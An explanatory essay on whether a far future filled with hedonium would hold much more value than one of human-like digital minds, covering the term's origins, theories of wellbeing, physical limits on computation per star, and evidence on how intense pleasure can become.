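# Hedonium or human-like minds: how much the value of the far future depends on the kind of minds created

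## What hedonium is and what it is compared with

Hedonium is hypothetical computing hardware that turns each unit of energy into as much pleasure as possible. Nobody knows how to build it. Philosophers discuss it when they consider how a civilisation should use its energy in the very long run. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) puts the number of galaxies that humanity could still affect at 20 billion. A civilisation that controlled a good part of them could run societies of people with full lives, who grow up, work, quarrel, fall in love and remember their childhoods. Or it could use the same energy for streamlined processes that do nothing except feel good. How much better, if at all, would the second future be than the first, and would the first already hold most of the value that those galaxies could yield?

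### Where the words come from

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that delay in settling space causes an enormous loss, which he described in terms of the very large number of people who would otherwise have lived happy lives. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-run future, took up this point in his blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), where he coined the word "hedonium". Shulman was writing for hedonistic utilitarians, who judge a future by the pleasure in it minus the pain, and he wanted to know where nearly all of that pleasure and pain would be.

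Shulman argued that present life is far from the most energy-efficient way to produce pleasure. Life on Earth captures a minute part of the Sun's output, and animal nervous systems use only some of that. Very efficient computers could run emulations (software copies) of those nervous systems on much less energy than the originals need. Most of what a nervous system does is not pleasure, so a designer who cares only about pleasure could pare the software down to the features pleasure requires. Shulman used the term "computronium" for mature computing hardware and defined hedonium as computronium "optimized to produce maximum pleasure per unit of energy". He called the counterpart for pain dolorium. Hedonium's yield is measured in "hedons per joule", where a hedon is a notional unit of pleasure.

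Shulman's post argues that if a civilisation spends any substantial part of a galaxy on hedonium or dolorium, human and animal life on Earth becomes negligible in the hedonist's total. This follows almost from scale alone. Shulman adds that computronium optimised for other tasks would also seem to matter less, by orders of magnitude. The second claim matters more for the comparison with human-like minds, because a digital society of human-like people is computronium doing another task. It therefore gives a hedonist's answer to the whole question, but Shulman states it in one hedged sentence, without a calculation.

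Simon Knutsson, in a reply to Shulman, pointed out that the per-joule measure excludes the cost and difficulty of producing the optimised hardware and its software. He was concerned that hardware for pain might be cheaper to make than hardware for pleasure, but the omission affects any comparison of designs. It presumably matters less the longer the hardware runs, which could be a very long time.

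The British philosopher David Pearce more often uses the word "utilitronium". In a 2013 essay, reprinted in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017), he describes it as relatively homogeneous matter and energy optimised for raw bliss. He also writes of a "utilitronium shockwave", in which self-replicating probes would spread outwards at close to the speed of light, converting the Galaxy and then the clusters of galaxies around it into utilitronium. Pearce presents the shockwave as a disguised implication of classical utilitarianism, but he doesn't recommend it. He rejects classical utilitarianism and is a negative utilitarian, someone who puts preventing suffering before creating pleasure. In an interview with Ludwig Raal, *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (2025), he calls the same thing a "hedonium shockwave", so for him the two words are more or less interchangeable.

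Others distinguish "hedonium" from "utilitronium". The EA Forum's reference entry *Hedonium* notes that "utilitronium" can also stand for whatever a theory takes to be the ultimate bearer of value, which for a preference utilitarian would be satisfied preferences. This broader sense is more useful because it lets "utilitronium" apply to non-hedonist theories too, with "hedonium" as the name for the hedonist's version.

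The fullest description of what the optimisation would remove comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an artificial intelligence whose final goal is hedonism and which fills the universe with hedonium. It would simulate reward circuitry but leave out memory, sensory perception, executive function and language. It could simulate at a coarse grain, ignoring the lower-level workings of neurons, and store the results of repeated computations in a lookup table. It might even have many minds share most of their underlying machinery, so that one physical process produced several experiences. Bostrom says these shortcuts could greatly increase the pleasure produced from a given amount of resources, but the machine would choose the ones that preserve pleasure according to *its* definition of pleasure. If that definition is wrong, the shortcuts may save energy by removing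 the pleasure itself.

### Three designs

"Human-like minds" covers a lot of ground, and it helps to fix two versions of them to set beside hedonium.

One comparison is with an ordinary human life run on a computer. Such a person would have the perception, memory, friendships, ambitions and bad days that people have now. One reason to assume that these lives run on computers is to make the comparison fairer. Biological humans need farms and heating, so if hedonium produced more pleasure per joule than they do, much of the gap would come from the hardware. If both run on the same hardware, any remaining gap comes from the difference between the minds.

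The other version keeps the person but changes their range of moods, producing a life that Pearce calls animated by "gradients of bliss". In the interview with Raal, he says that human experience now runs, schematically, from −10 to +10. He would like to see minds that range from +70 to +100. These minds would still have better and worse days, and the differences would still carry information. Someone who burned a hand would feel a dip from superb to very good instead of pain, and would still pull the hand away. As evidence that this could work, Pearce cites the small number of people whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic. They are exceptionally happy nearly all the time, yet they respond to what happens around them and tend to be energetic and productive. He contrasts their condition with "wireheading", the direct electrical stimulation of the brain's reward centres. Wireheading feels equally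 good whatever is going on and so, in his view, destroys the sensitivity to good and bad news on which intelligence depends.

Pearce has biology in mind, mainly genome editing, and he doubts that any classical digital computer could have a unified conscious mind. The design does not depend on his being right about that. A digital mind with a human range of faculties and a raised range of moods is the natural alternative to hedonium, since it would keep nearly everything in a human mind except the misery.

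Pearce's figures can't be a true measuring scale. +70 is only seven times +10, yet he says it would be orders of magnitude richer than today's peak experiences. He also calls the contrast between +70 and +100 immense. If the scale were true, a mind that spent its time evenly between +70 and +100 would average 85, only 15 per cent below a mind that stayed at +100 for ever. Varying moods would then make little difference, and if hedonium were still far better per joule, the reason would have to be the energy saved by stripping out the other faculties, or pleasures more intense than a human-like mind can hold. Since the scale isn't true, the loss from varying moods may be larger than 15 per cent, but we can't work out how much larger from these figures.

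Hedonium, the remaining design, has only what pleasure needs, so (if Bostrom's list of economies is right) it has no past, surroundings, language or plans. Pearce observes that gradients of bliss attract at least some people while utilitronium appeals to almost no one. He suggests that one reason is the anticipated loss of self, since undifferentiated bliss made from a person's matter wouldn't be that person. He is not sure the reaction is consistent, because people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy goes on too long or that they lost their sense of identity while it lasted.

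A simpler reason for caution about this reaction is that fear of losing oneself is only a reason not to *become* hedonium. Choosing what to create in distant galaxies need not involve converting anybody, because the galaxies are, as far as anyone knows, empty of life. Someone could refuse to be converted and still think that hedonium was the best thing to make from a lifeless star. Those who find it worthless even there need an argument about what makes existence good for the one who exists.

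### Best by whose standard

Hedonium is the most valuable use of a given amount of energy only if hedonism is true. Hedonism is one of the three main accounts of wellbeing, or what makes a life go well for the one who lives it. As Moorhouse and MacAskill describe these accounts, hedonists hold that wellbeing depends only on good and bad conscious experiences. Objective-list theorists say that goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty also improve a life, beyond the pleasure they bring. Preference-satisfactionists hold that wellbeing is getting what one wants, in some suitable sense of "want".

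In ordinary life the three theories rarely disagree about what makes people better off. Money, schooling and health tend to make people happier, give them more of the objective goods and help them get what they want, so a charity can usually do its work without choosing between the theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that this agreement only happens to hold in present circumstances. A civilisation that can design its own beings could produce bliss without knowledge or friends, or satisfied desires with hardly any good experience. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", which are blissful but lack meaningful autonomy or growth. An objective-list theorist may think that nearly everything of value is missing from this future. A hedonist may see the opposite future, full of striving, understanding and love, as a tremendous waste of resources that could have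 run happiness machines.

Efficiency also matters on theories of well-being other than hedonism, each of which has its own optimum. For a preference theorist, utilitronium might be a mind with a few strong desires that take almost no resources to satisfy. An objective-list theorist who wants as much knowledge and friendship as possible from each joule has to ask what kind of good friendship uses the least energy, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be one between two humans. Humans did not evolve to be efficient at any of these things, so human-like minds probably fall short of the optimum on each theory, though by different amounts.

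To compare universes, one also needs a way to combine the wellbeing of the lives in them. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of its members' wellbeing, so ten minds at a given level are worth ten times as much as one. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, with fixed resources, the best population on this view might be a vast number of beings, each with comparatively low welfare, if each needs few enough resources. The total view also subtracts suffering, and ordinary human lives contain a good deal of it. This counts against the first design but not against Pearce's.

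All this assumes that hedonium and digital minds have moral status, meaning that what happens to them matters for its own sake and not just because of its effects on others. Most people think a dog has moral status and a thermostat doesn't. Digital minds are a hard case, and hedonium is harder still, because optimising it removes many of the features (memory, wants, a continuing self) by which people recognise a being whose interests count. If hedonium has no moral status, or much less than a person has, its hedons per joule don't count in its favour.

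### The share of achievable value

To measure how much value a human-like future would lose, we can use Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, which gives extinction the value 0 and a "best feasible future" the value 1. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They set the values in between by comparing a certain future with a gamble between these two outcomes. For example, a future has the value 0.5 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of each. A future's value is therefore its share of achievable value, and futures above 0.5 count as "mostly great".

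The simplest case is a linear view, on which twice the resources, used equally well, yield twice the value. Suppose that human-like minds produce *v* units of value per joule, that the best possible design produces *k* times as much, and that either way the civilisation has *E* joules to spend. Then a universe of human-like minds reaches this share:

$$\frac{vE}{kvE} = \frac{1}{k}$$

If the best design is twice as good per joule, human-like minds get half of what was achievable. At ten times they get a tenth, and at a million times a millionth. The amount of energy drops out, so a larger universe does nothing to improve the share. (If the best feasible future would itself fall somewhat short of a universe full of the best design, the share of the human-like one is a little higher than 1/*k*.)

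For a hedonist who holds the total view, *k* is a product of separate factors. If a joule could support ten times as many hedonium minds as human-like ones, and each felt ten times as much pleasure, *k* would be 100, and the human-like universe would have one per cent of the hedonium universe's value. Doubts about whether hedonium feels anything, or about how much its feelings count, lower *k*. Because the factors multiply, modest disagreements about each can lead to very different percentages.

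Whatever the view, a future with a small share can still be good. If *k* is a million, human-like minds across 20 billion galaxies would be worth as much as 20,000 galaxies filled entirely with the best design. They would also be worth far more than the utopias most people imagine. The "common-sense utopia" that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe has a hundred billion free and very happy people at any one time, but it stays near the Sun. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that one flourishing galaxy might be worth billions of futures that never left the solar system. The people in the human-like universe would be equally happy whether its share was one millionth or one.

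A low share does affect how much risk someone with a linear view should accept. If *k* is 1,000, a guaranteed universe of flourishing people is worth the same as a 1-in-1,000 chance of a universe of the best design, with extinction otherwise. If the chance is 1 in 500, the gamble is twice as good as the guarantee. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that linear views can seem fanatical when they imply that such bets are worth taking. This is one of their reasons for considering a bounded view, on which value approaches a limit that no future can exceed.

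## How many minds the same energy could support

To work out *k*, the factor by which the best design beats human-like minds per joule, a hedonist needs to know how many minds a given amount of energy can run. A human brain uses about 20 watts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, enough to power roughly 2 × 10²⁵ brains. Biological people could use only a little of that light, so the figure is most useful as a yardstick for computers that capture a star's whole output.

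### From starlight to lives

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates how many human minds computers could simulate using the energy of the stars in the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy. He takes the supercluster to contain about 10¹³ stars, and supposes that a planet-sized computer built with advanced molecular nanotechnology could perform 10⁴² operations per second using the energy of one star. He estimates that a human brain performs at most 10¹⁷ operations per second, and thinks that simulating its surroundings in enough detail to seem real would not add much. These figures imply 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer for each second of delay.

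Around a star like the Sun, each of those minds would have about 40 watts, twice what a brain uses. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on hardware being more energy-efficient than a brain, but it does depend on digital minds being possible and on someone building computers around ten trillion stars.

Bostrom also gives a more cautious estimate of ten billion biological people per star, or 10²³ in the supercluster. The digital estimate is 10¹⁵ times as large. Nearly all of this gap comes from unused starlight. Each biological person's share is about 4 × 10¹⁶ watts, and most of it escapes into space. So the gap doesn't favor hedonium over digital people, who could run on the same computers.

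The figure of 10⁴² operations comes from Robert Bradbury's design for a "Matrioshka brain", nested shells around a star in which each shell computes with the waste heat of the one inside it. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright 2023) found little or no advantage in nesting the shells. This counts against the design more than against Bostrom's figure, because the physical limit for a single shell is well above 10⁴².

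### The physical limit

That limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that a computer must release some heat whenever it erases information. The minimum for one bit is

$$Q = k_B T \ln 2$$

where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant (no relation to the *k* above). At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, applied the limit to a structure that encloses a Sun-like star and runs at about 290 kelvin. They got at most 10⁴⁷ bit operations per second. Allowing about a thousand of these for each FLOP, an arithmetical step such as multiplying two numbers, leaves at most 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second.

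The number of minds that could run on that much computation depends on how much each mind needs. In his report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. The table combines these figures with the two estimates for a star, treating Bostrom's "operations" as roughly comparable to FLOP.

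| Operations per second from one star | Operations per second for one mind | Minds per star | Power per mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴² (Bostrom) | 10¹⁷ (Bostrom) | 10²⁵ | 40 watts |
| 10⁴⁴ (Scharf and Witkowski) | 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's best guess) | 10²⁹ | 0.004 watts |
| 10⁴⁴ (Scharf and Witkowski) | 10²¹ (Carlsmith's high figure) | 10²³ | 4,000 watts |

Carlsmith's estimates are for matching the brain's performance on tasks. A program could do that and still feel nothing, or feel something only if it copied the brain in more detail, which might take far more computation. The table also assumes hardware at the limit, and present hardware is far from it. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues say in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) that modern computers use a billion times the minimum energy. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives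 a figure of about 10,000 times, but only for switching energy, which may explain some of the difference.

There is also disagreement about how much more energy-efficient than the brain a digital mind could be. A forum post, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes an earlier argument that the brain already works near Landauer's limit. If the earlier argument were right, a digital mind that erased as many bits at the same temperature couldn't use much less than 20 watts, and the 0.004 watts in the table would be far too low.

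Most of this uncertainty cancels out of *k*, because hardware that is ten times as energy-efficient runs ten times as many people and ten times as much hedonium on the same energy. Some hardware might suit one of the designs better, though, and then the cancellation could fail.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer can in principle avoid erasing anything. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) describes a computer that stores every intermediate result, copies out the answer, then reverses its steps to return to its starting state. It needs energy only to set up the input and write the output. In practice it would also have to correct errors, which does erase information, and it would need fresh memory from time to time. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) notes that the original method needs exponentially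 more memory for some computations, although later methods offer better trade-offs between memory and time.

Hedonium might gain more from such hardware than people would, because a person keeps taking in new information and forming memories, both of which use up fresh memory, while hedonium as Bostrom describes it does neither. This is speculative. If the hardware worked really well, a civilisation might run out of matter for memory before it ran out of energy, and pleasure per joule would then be the wrong thing to maximise.

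Waiting for the universe to cool would help both designs equally. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature, and Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation that saved its energy until then could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computation with it. But the universe's final temperature is slightly above absolute zero, so a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of erasures, and the civilisation would still have to choose what to run.

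### What a mind spends its computation on

The same hardware might run more minds as hedonium than as people because human-like minds use computation for more than feeling. They have to see, move, remember and talk, and they need a simulated world to do these things in. Suppose a fraction *f* of a mind's computation produces the felt quality of its experience, and designers can remove the rest without changing how the experience feels. The same hardware then supports 1/*f* times as many minds, each with equally intense pleasure. That is ten times as many if *f* is 10 per cent, and a hundred times as many if *f* is 1 per cent.

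These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured *f* and it isn't clear how anyone could. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) offers the best support for a low value, observing that large parts of the brain seem to matter little for how aware someone is. Much of the cortex processes high-resolution vision, for example, yet blind people appear to be just as aware as people with perfect sight.

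Removing vision would fall far short of allowing ten times as many minds. Carlsmith estimates that the visual cortex holds about 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. If computation is roughly proportional to the number of neurons, removing a tenth of it makes room for only 11 per cent more minds. Leaving out the simulated world would also save little, if Bostrom is right that it adds little to the computation needed for the brain. To reach ten times as many minds, designers would have to remove most of memory, language, planning and movement as well. The fact that blind people are fully aware without one faculty doesn't show that a mind could be aware without nearly all of them.

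Some of the overhead may also be part of what pleasure is. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman leaves room for the possibility that pleasure involves access to conscious reflection and connections to memory and decision-making. A designer would then have to keep some of that machinery. If a fraction *s* of the overhead has to stay, the gain is

$$\frac{1}{f + s(1-f)}$$

Keeping a fifth of the overhead reduces the gain from 10 to about 3.6 when *f* is 10 per cent, and from 100 to about 4.8 when *f* is 1 per cent. The gain can't exceed 5 however small *f* is. It therefore depends heavily on how much supporting machinery pleasure needs. Once that machinery is more than a few per cent of the mind, its size matters more than how small the felt part is.

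A defender of hedonium could fairly reply that it needs only one kind of pleasure that feels good enough and requires little else, perhaps something like warmth or relief. Such a pleasure might exist even if most pleasures depend on other faculties. The pleasure of a good conversation, for example, probably can't survive the loss of language, because understanding the other person is part of what feels good.

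There must be a limit, though, to how far a mind can be stripped down. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on the EA Forum, describes an electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure" and the other "pain". Hardly anyone would care which way it pointed, but it's hard to say how much more than a switch is needed. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories of consciousness, once they are specific enough to apply to computers, seem to imply that extremely small systems are conscious. If such a theory is true, *f* could be far below 1 per cent, and a hundredfold gain would be an underestimate. Whether systems that small would feel anything is a separate and difficult question.

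Designers could also make the human-like minds more efficient. Carlsmith points out that the brain is only one example of a system that can do what it does, so the minimum computation for the same tasks could be lower than any of his estimates. If better software ran a person's other faculties on a tenth of the computation they use now and left the felt part unchanged, hedonium's advantage would fall from 10 to about 1.9, or from 100 to about 11. Comparing hedonium with a faithful copy of a human brain therefore overstates hedonium's advantage, unless the civilisation wants faithful copies.

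On these illustrative numbers, overhead alone could reduce the value of a universe of human-like minds to between 1 per cent and about half of what a hedonist would consider achievable. The top of that range would barely count as a mostly-great future.

### Super-beneficiaries

Overhead is one of several reasons why some minds might get more well-being from a joule than others. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources" a super-beneficiary. They list nine ways digital minds could surpass humans at this.

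Because digital minds are software, they can copy themselves as fast as someone can supply hardware, so their population could grow very quickly. They also don't need housing or transport, and they don't fall ill. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year, which would be 120 times as much life. Being software might also let them think thousands or even millions of times faster than humans. But a mind that runs twice as fast needs roughly twice the hardware, so speed adds less to efficiency than it seems to. It mainly lets one individual fit more life into a calendar year.

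Evolution limits human enjoyment through hunger, boredom and tolerance. Engineers could relax these limits so that a mind felt good more of the time (hedonic skew). They might also be able to create pleasures more intense than any human brain can have (hedonic range), though Shulman and Bostrom regard this as more speculative.

Preference theories add two dimensions. A mind could have preferences that take few resources to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist, or it could have preferences of superhuman strength. Shulman and Bostrom see a difficulty with the second. The usual way of measuring a preference's strength compares it only with the same agent's other preferences, so claiming that one being wants something more than another does requires a common scale.

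Digital minds could also achieve objective-list goods to an extreme degree. One could pursue very intricate projects without losing motivation, or begin life with extensive moral knowledge and never do wrong. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship might reduce to components such as loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, which designers could recombine more efficiently.

The remaining dimension, mind scale, bears most directly on how many minds to make. If welfare grows more slowly than energy use as minds get larger, the best use of energy is to run a vast number of tiny minds. If it grows faster, a few giant minds are best. For example, if welfare grew with the square root of energy use, a mind that used a hundredth as much energy as a human-like one would have a tenth of the welfare, making it ten times as efficient. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence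 if efficiency peaked at human size, unless the idea of wellbeing is itself tied to human nature. That seems right, but we can infer little from it about how much there is to gain, since the peak could be close to human size, or so flat that reaching it would hardly help.

They conclude from this list that the case for digital super-beneficiaries is robust. Some of the dimensions matter only on particular theories of wellbeing, and some could add more than others. But there are many of them, and digital minds need only one to work to become super-beneficiaries. If each of the nine had an independent 30% chance of working (my figure, again only for illustration), the chance that at least one works would be 96%.

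The nine routes aren't independent, however. All of them require digital minds to have moral status, which Shulman and Bostrom assume. If the chance of that were 50%, the chance of a gain from at least one route couldn't exceed 50%, however many routes there were. Shulman and Bostrom also conclude that digital minds would surpass *biological* humans, which is easier to establish than that hedonium would surpass digital people. Digital people would be as easy to copy as hedonium, live as cheaply and run as fast. With Pearce's gradients of bliss, they would also have most of the benefit of hedonic skew. For a hedonist, that leaves mind scale (with the savings on overhead) and hedonic range as the differences between the two designs, and the case for at least one large gain is much weaker with two routes than with nine.

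## How intense pleasure and pain could become

Hedonium would do without a person's other faculties, and it might also feel more intense pleasure than human-like minds do. To measure the difference, we need to say what it means for one experience to be, for example, ten times as good as another.

### What "ten times as good" means

People can rank pleasures fairly easily. Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, points out that eating bread is more pleasant than eating flour and less pleasant than eating cookies. Someone who keeps eating bread might enjoy the first four slices, feel indifferent to the next two, and suffer if they eat more than seven. So pleasures seem to have an order and a zero point, but we can't infer from this how many times better cookies are than bread.

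One way to measure how many times better one experience is than another is to compare durations. If someone is indifferent between one hour of experience A and ten hours of experience B, then A is ten times as good per hour. Another way is to compare gambles. If the same person is indifferent between a certain hour of B and a 10% chance of an hour of A, with a neutral hour otherwise, then A is again ten times as good. Health economists ask patients both kinds of question, and Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale for futures uses the second method.

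The two methods can disagree. A cautious person might want a 20% chance of A before giving up a certain hour of B, which makes A only five times as good. A person who gets bored of B would value ten hours of it at less than ten times one hour. Both methods also measure what people want, which for a hedonist is only indirect evidence of how people feel. A mother might rate the day her child was born above a year of pleasant evenings because she loves the child, rather than because the day contained that much pleasure. Somebody also has to have had both experiences to compare them. Nobody has had hedonium's experiences, and hedonium as Bostrom describes it has no memory, so it could not make the comparison either.

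A third method counts noticeable differences. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, imagine raising someone's pain from zero by tiny amounts and counting a step each time the person notices a change. The count ends when the person passes out or stops noticing any increase. They use the thought experiment to argue that a being with a wider range of feeling would differ from us in what it feels, not only in how finely it divides the same range.

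That seems right, but the number of steps need not be proportional to intensity. We often notice a change in a stimulus only when it exceeds a fixed percentage, a pattern known as Weber's law. Suppose pleasure works like this and the smallest noticeable increase is 10 per cent. Making the faintest pleasure ten times as intense then takes about 24 steps, and making it a hundred times as intense takes about 48. The second of these pleasures is ten times as intense as the first but only twice as many steps above the faintest. Knutsson (2017) adds that we might think a machine built to maximise the number of steps had cheated, since we might not recognise it as feeling more than a human does.

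A more basic doubt is whether pleasures share any single quantity at all. Being massaged, listening to Rachmaninoff and being in love feel very different. If they have no quality in common, there is nothing for one to have ten times as much of. Some philosophers answer that pleasures are alike in how we respond to them, for example by wanting them to continue. Moen thinks this is backwards, since we want pancakes because they taste pleasant. He prefers "dimensionalism", the view that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of one dimension along which experiences vary, much as all sounds vary in loudness. If he is right, it at least makes sense to say that one pleasure is ten times as intense as another, although it may still be very hard to find out whether it is.

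### The best human experiences

Moorhouse and MacAskill cite two accounts of how good experience can get. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky, describing his epilepsy, wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss it brought. Taken literally, trading ten years for five seconds would imply that the bliss was about 60 million times as good as ordinary life. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade. In *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, Gómez-Emilsson (2019) attributes a nearly identical line about the ten years to Prince Myshkin, a character in Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot*, but thinks Dostoevsky was describing his own experience.

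Other people have reported similar experiences. Gómez-Emilsson cites patients with ecstatic seizures, including a 64-year-old woman who described an immense joy beyond any physical sensation. Some meditators describe "jhanas", states of absorption in which pleasant sensations build into ecstasy. Users of the psychedelic drug 5-MeO-DMT told him that a strong dose was at least a hundred times as intense as normal experience. He admits there are many reasons to doubt this figure. It also refers to the intensity and "quantity" of consciousness, which might be very high in an experience that wasn't especially pleasant.

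Some people make similar claims about pain. The entomologist Justin Schmidt, who let more than 80 species of insect sting him, rated the stings from 1 to 4 and said that one sting at each level was equivalent to about ten at the level below. On that reading, a sting rated 4 hurts about a thousand times as much as one rated 1. Cluster headache sufferers use a ten-point scale on which, according to the patients' group Cluster Busters, a 10 is ten times as intense as a 5. These multiples are the impressions of people who know the pains well, rather than estimates derived from trade-offs or gambles.

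Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Their description matches a pilot survey that Gómez-Emilsson ran in 2019 for the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, and that he and Percy later published in a journal. He paid 110 people $1.75 each on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and discarded 13 responses that seemed to come from bots. The remaining 97 people named their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences and rated them on a slider from 0 to 10. They also estimated how many times more intense the top experience was than the second.

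The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. After Gómez-Emilsson and Percy removed ambiguous and inconsistent answers, 77 people remained for each question, and at least three-quarters of them gave a ratio of 1.5 or more. These ratios were mostly larger than those implied by the slider ratings, where scores of 10 and 8 imply a ratio of 1.25. For pleasure, this was true of 88 per cent of the respondents whose answers allowed the comparison. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suspect a "kink" in the scale, with people using most of it for everyday experiences and fitting the extremes between about 8 and 10. People may also exaggerate when asked "how many times", and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

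It has other weaknesses, several of which Gómez-Emilsson points out himself. He didn't say whether he was asking about the best minute of someone's life or the best month. People had to remember experiences from years before and put numbers on them. In one place he quotes the pleasure question in reverse, as asking how many times better the *second*-best experience was than the best, so it isn't clear what every respondent saw. The journal article calls the respondents highly educated because they had a "master's qualification". According to Gómez-Emilsson's earlier account, "Masters" is a badge that Mechanical Turk gives to workers with a good record, and he required it for only 90 of the 110 responses.

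Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people whose experiences followed either a normal or a lognormal distribution. The normal distribution, in which extremes are rare, hardly ever produced a best experience twice as intense as the second best. The lognormal distribution, which has a heavier tail, matched respondents' answers much better. But this match is only indirect evidence about the experiences themselves. If respondents guess carelessly at how many times more intense one experience was than another, a few will write very large numbers, and the answers will look heavy-tailed whatever the respondents felt.

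They conclude, cautiously, that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, because it would take only about six more doublings to get there (six doublings make 64 and seven make 128). This could well be true without giving hedonium much of an advantage. Suppose that on some accurate scale the faintest pleasure is 0.1, ordinary contentment is 5 and the best experience is 10. The best experience is then a hundred times as intense as the faintest pleasure, but only twice as intense as contentment. Hedonium's advantage per joule, *k*, depends on how far the peak exceeds an average hour, and the survey didn't cover average hours.

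Among the pleasures that people named, falling in love came up 42 times, the birth of children 41 times, and marriage 21 times. Hedonium has no one to love and no children, so a designer would have to produce such feelings without the events that usually cause them. The bliss that some seizures cause suggests that this is possible, since it doesn't seem to depend on a happy event. Four respondents named the drug MDMA, which Gómez-Emilsson thinks is a lot, given how few people have taken it.

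### The fat-tail argument

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the spread of human experience as part of a more general argument. On a linear view, each parcel of resources adds its value to the total independently of the others. Some arrangement must then yield the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement as many times as possible. They leave open whether it would be as large as a planet whose history spans an epoch, as small as a brief, simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, or something else.

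This alone doesn't show that other futures are much worse, because a civilisation might have many arrangements to choose from that are nearly as good as the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that very few come close, because value per unit of resources probably has a "fat tail", meaning that a small number of uses are far better than nearly all the rest. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers follow this pattern, and they say that the good different global health programmes do for the same money does too. If the pattern also holds for what a civilisation could build with the resources of galaxies, a universe of free and happy people would probably miss most of the possible value.

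The analogies support a fat-tailed distribution, but they are weaker evidence of how far the tail extends. City sizes have a fat tail, but no city can hold more people than the world does. Knowing that a few cities are enormous doesn't tell us the maximum possible size, and the maximum is what matters for hedonium. It is also unclear how to draw the distribution, because nobody has a list of the things a civilisation could build, let alone the resources each would need.

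Differences among humans give some evidence of how intense experiences could become. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that Russell and Dostoevsky had very similar brains, and ask what more complex and powerful minds might feel. A seizure lasts seconds and leaves most of the brain's structure unchanged. If it can lift someone far above their normal level of pleasure, then human brains are capable of much more pleasure than they normally feel, and the limit for designed minds is at least that high. But all the evidence comes from one kind of brain, so we can't tell whether that limit is twice as high as the best human moment or a million times as high.

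Russell's and Dostoevsky's best moments also happened in human minds, so designers could presumably make such experiences more common in improved human-like minds. The range of intensity among humans therefore weakens the case for a future of people who feel roughly as we do now, but somewhat strengthens the case for one whose people feel much better. To surpass those improved people in intensity, hedonium would have to stay at a peak that they reach only at times, or have pleasures that no human-like mind could have. Evidence from humans doesn't show whether such pleasures are possible.

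Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that, whatever this evidence shows, someone who is merely unsure whether the distribution has a fat tail should expect one, because averaging a fat-tailed distribution with a thin-tailed one still gives a fat tail. How much this matters depends on whether one averages the value of the best design or the share of that value that human-like minds would achieve. Suppose the best design is equally likely to be 2 times or 1,000 times as good per joule as human-like minds. On average it is 501 times as good, which suggests that human-like minds would achieve about 0.2 per cent of the possible value. But their share is 50 per cent in the first case and 0.1 per cent in the second, an average of about 25 per cent.

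Both calculations are correct. A hedonist choosing today which design to build should use the 501, because she values every hedon equally and hedonium offers far more of them in expectation. Someone who wants to know how much of the achievable value a human-like future is likely to capture should use the 25 per cent. Hedonium can be the better bet because of uncertainty about the tail, but it doesn't follow that human-like minds would probably lose nearly all the value.

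### Why the ceiling might be low

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy consider six arguments against their own hypothesis, and some of these are much weaker when applied to designed minds. For example, a neuron that has just fired must recover before it can fire again, which limits how active a brain can be. They reply that this doesn't establish how high the limit is, and a computer needn't have the same one. People also get used to good fortune and drift back towards their usual mood. This makes it hard to stay very happy, rather than to become very happy, and designers might be able to remove the tendency.

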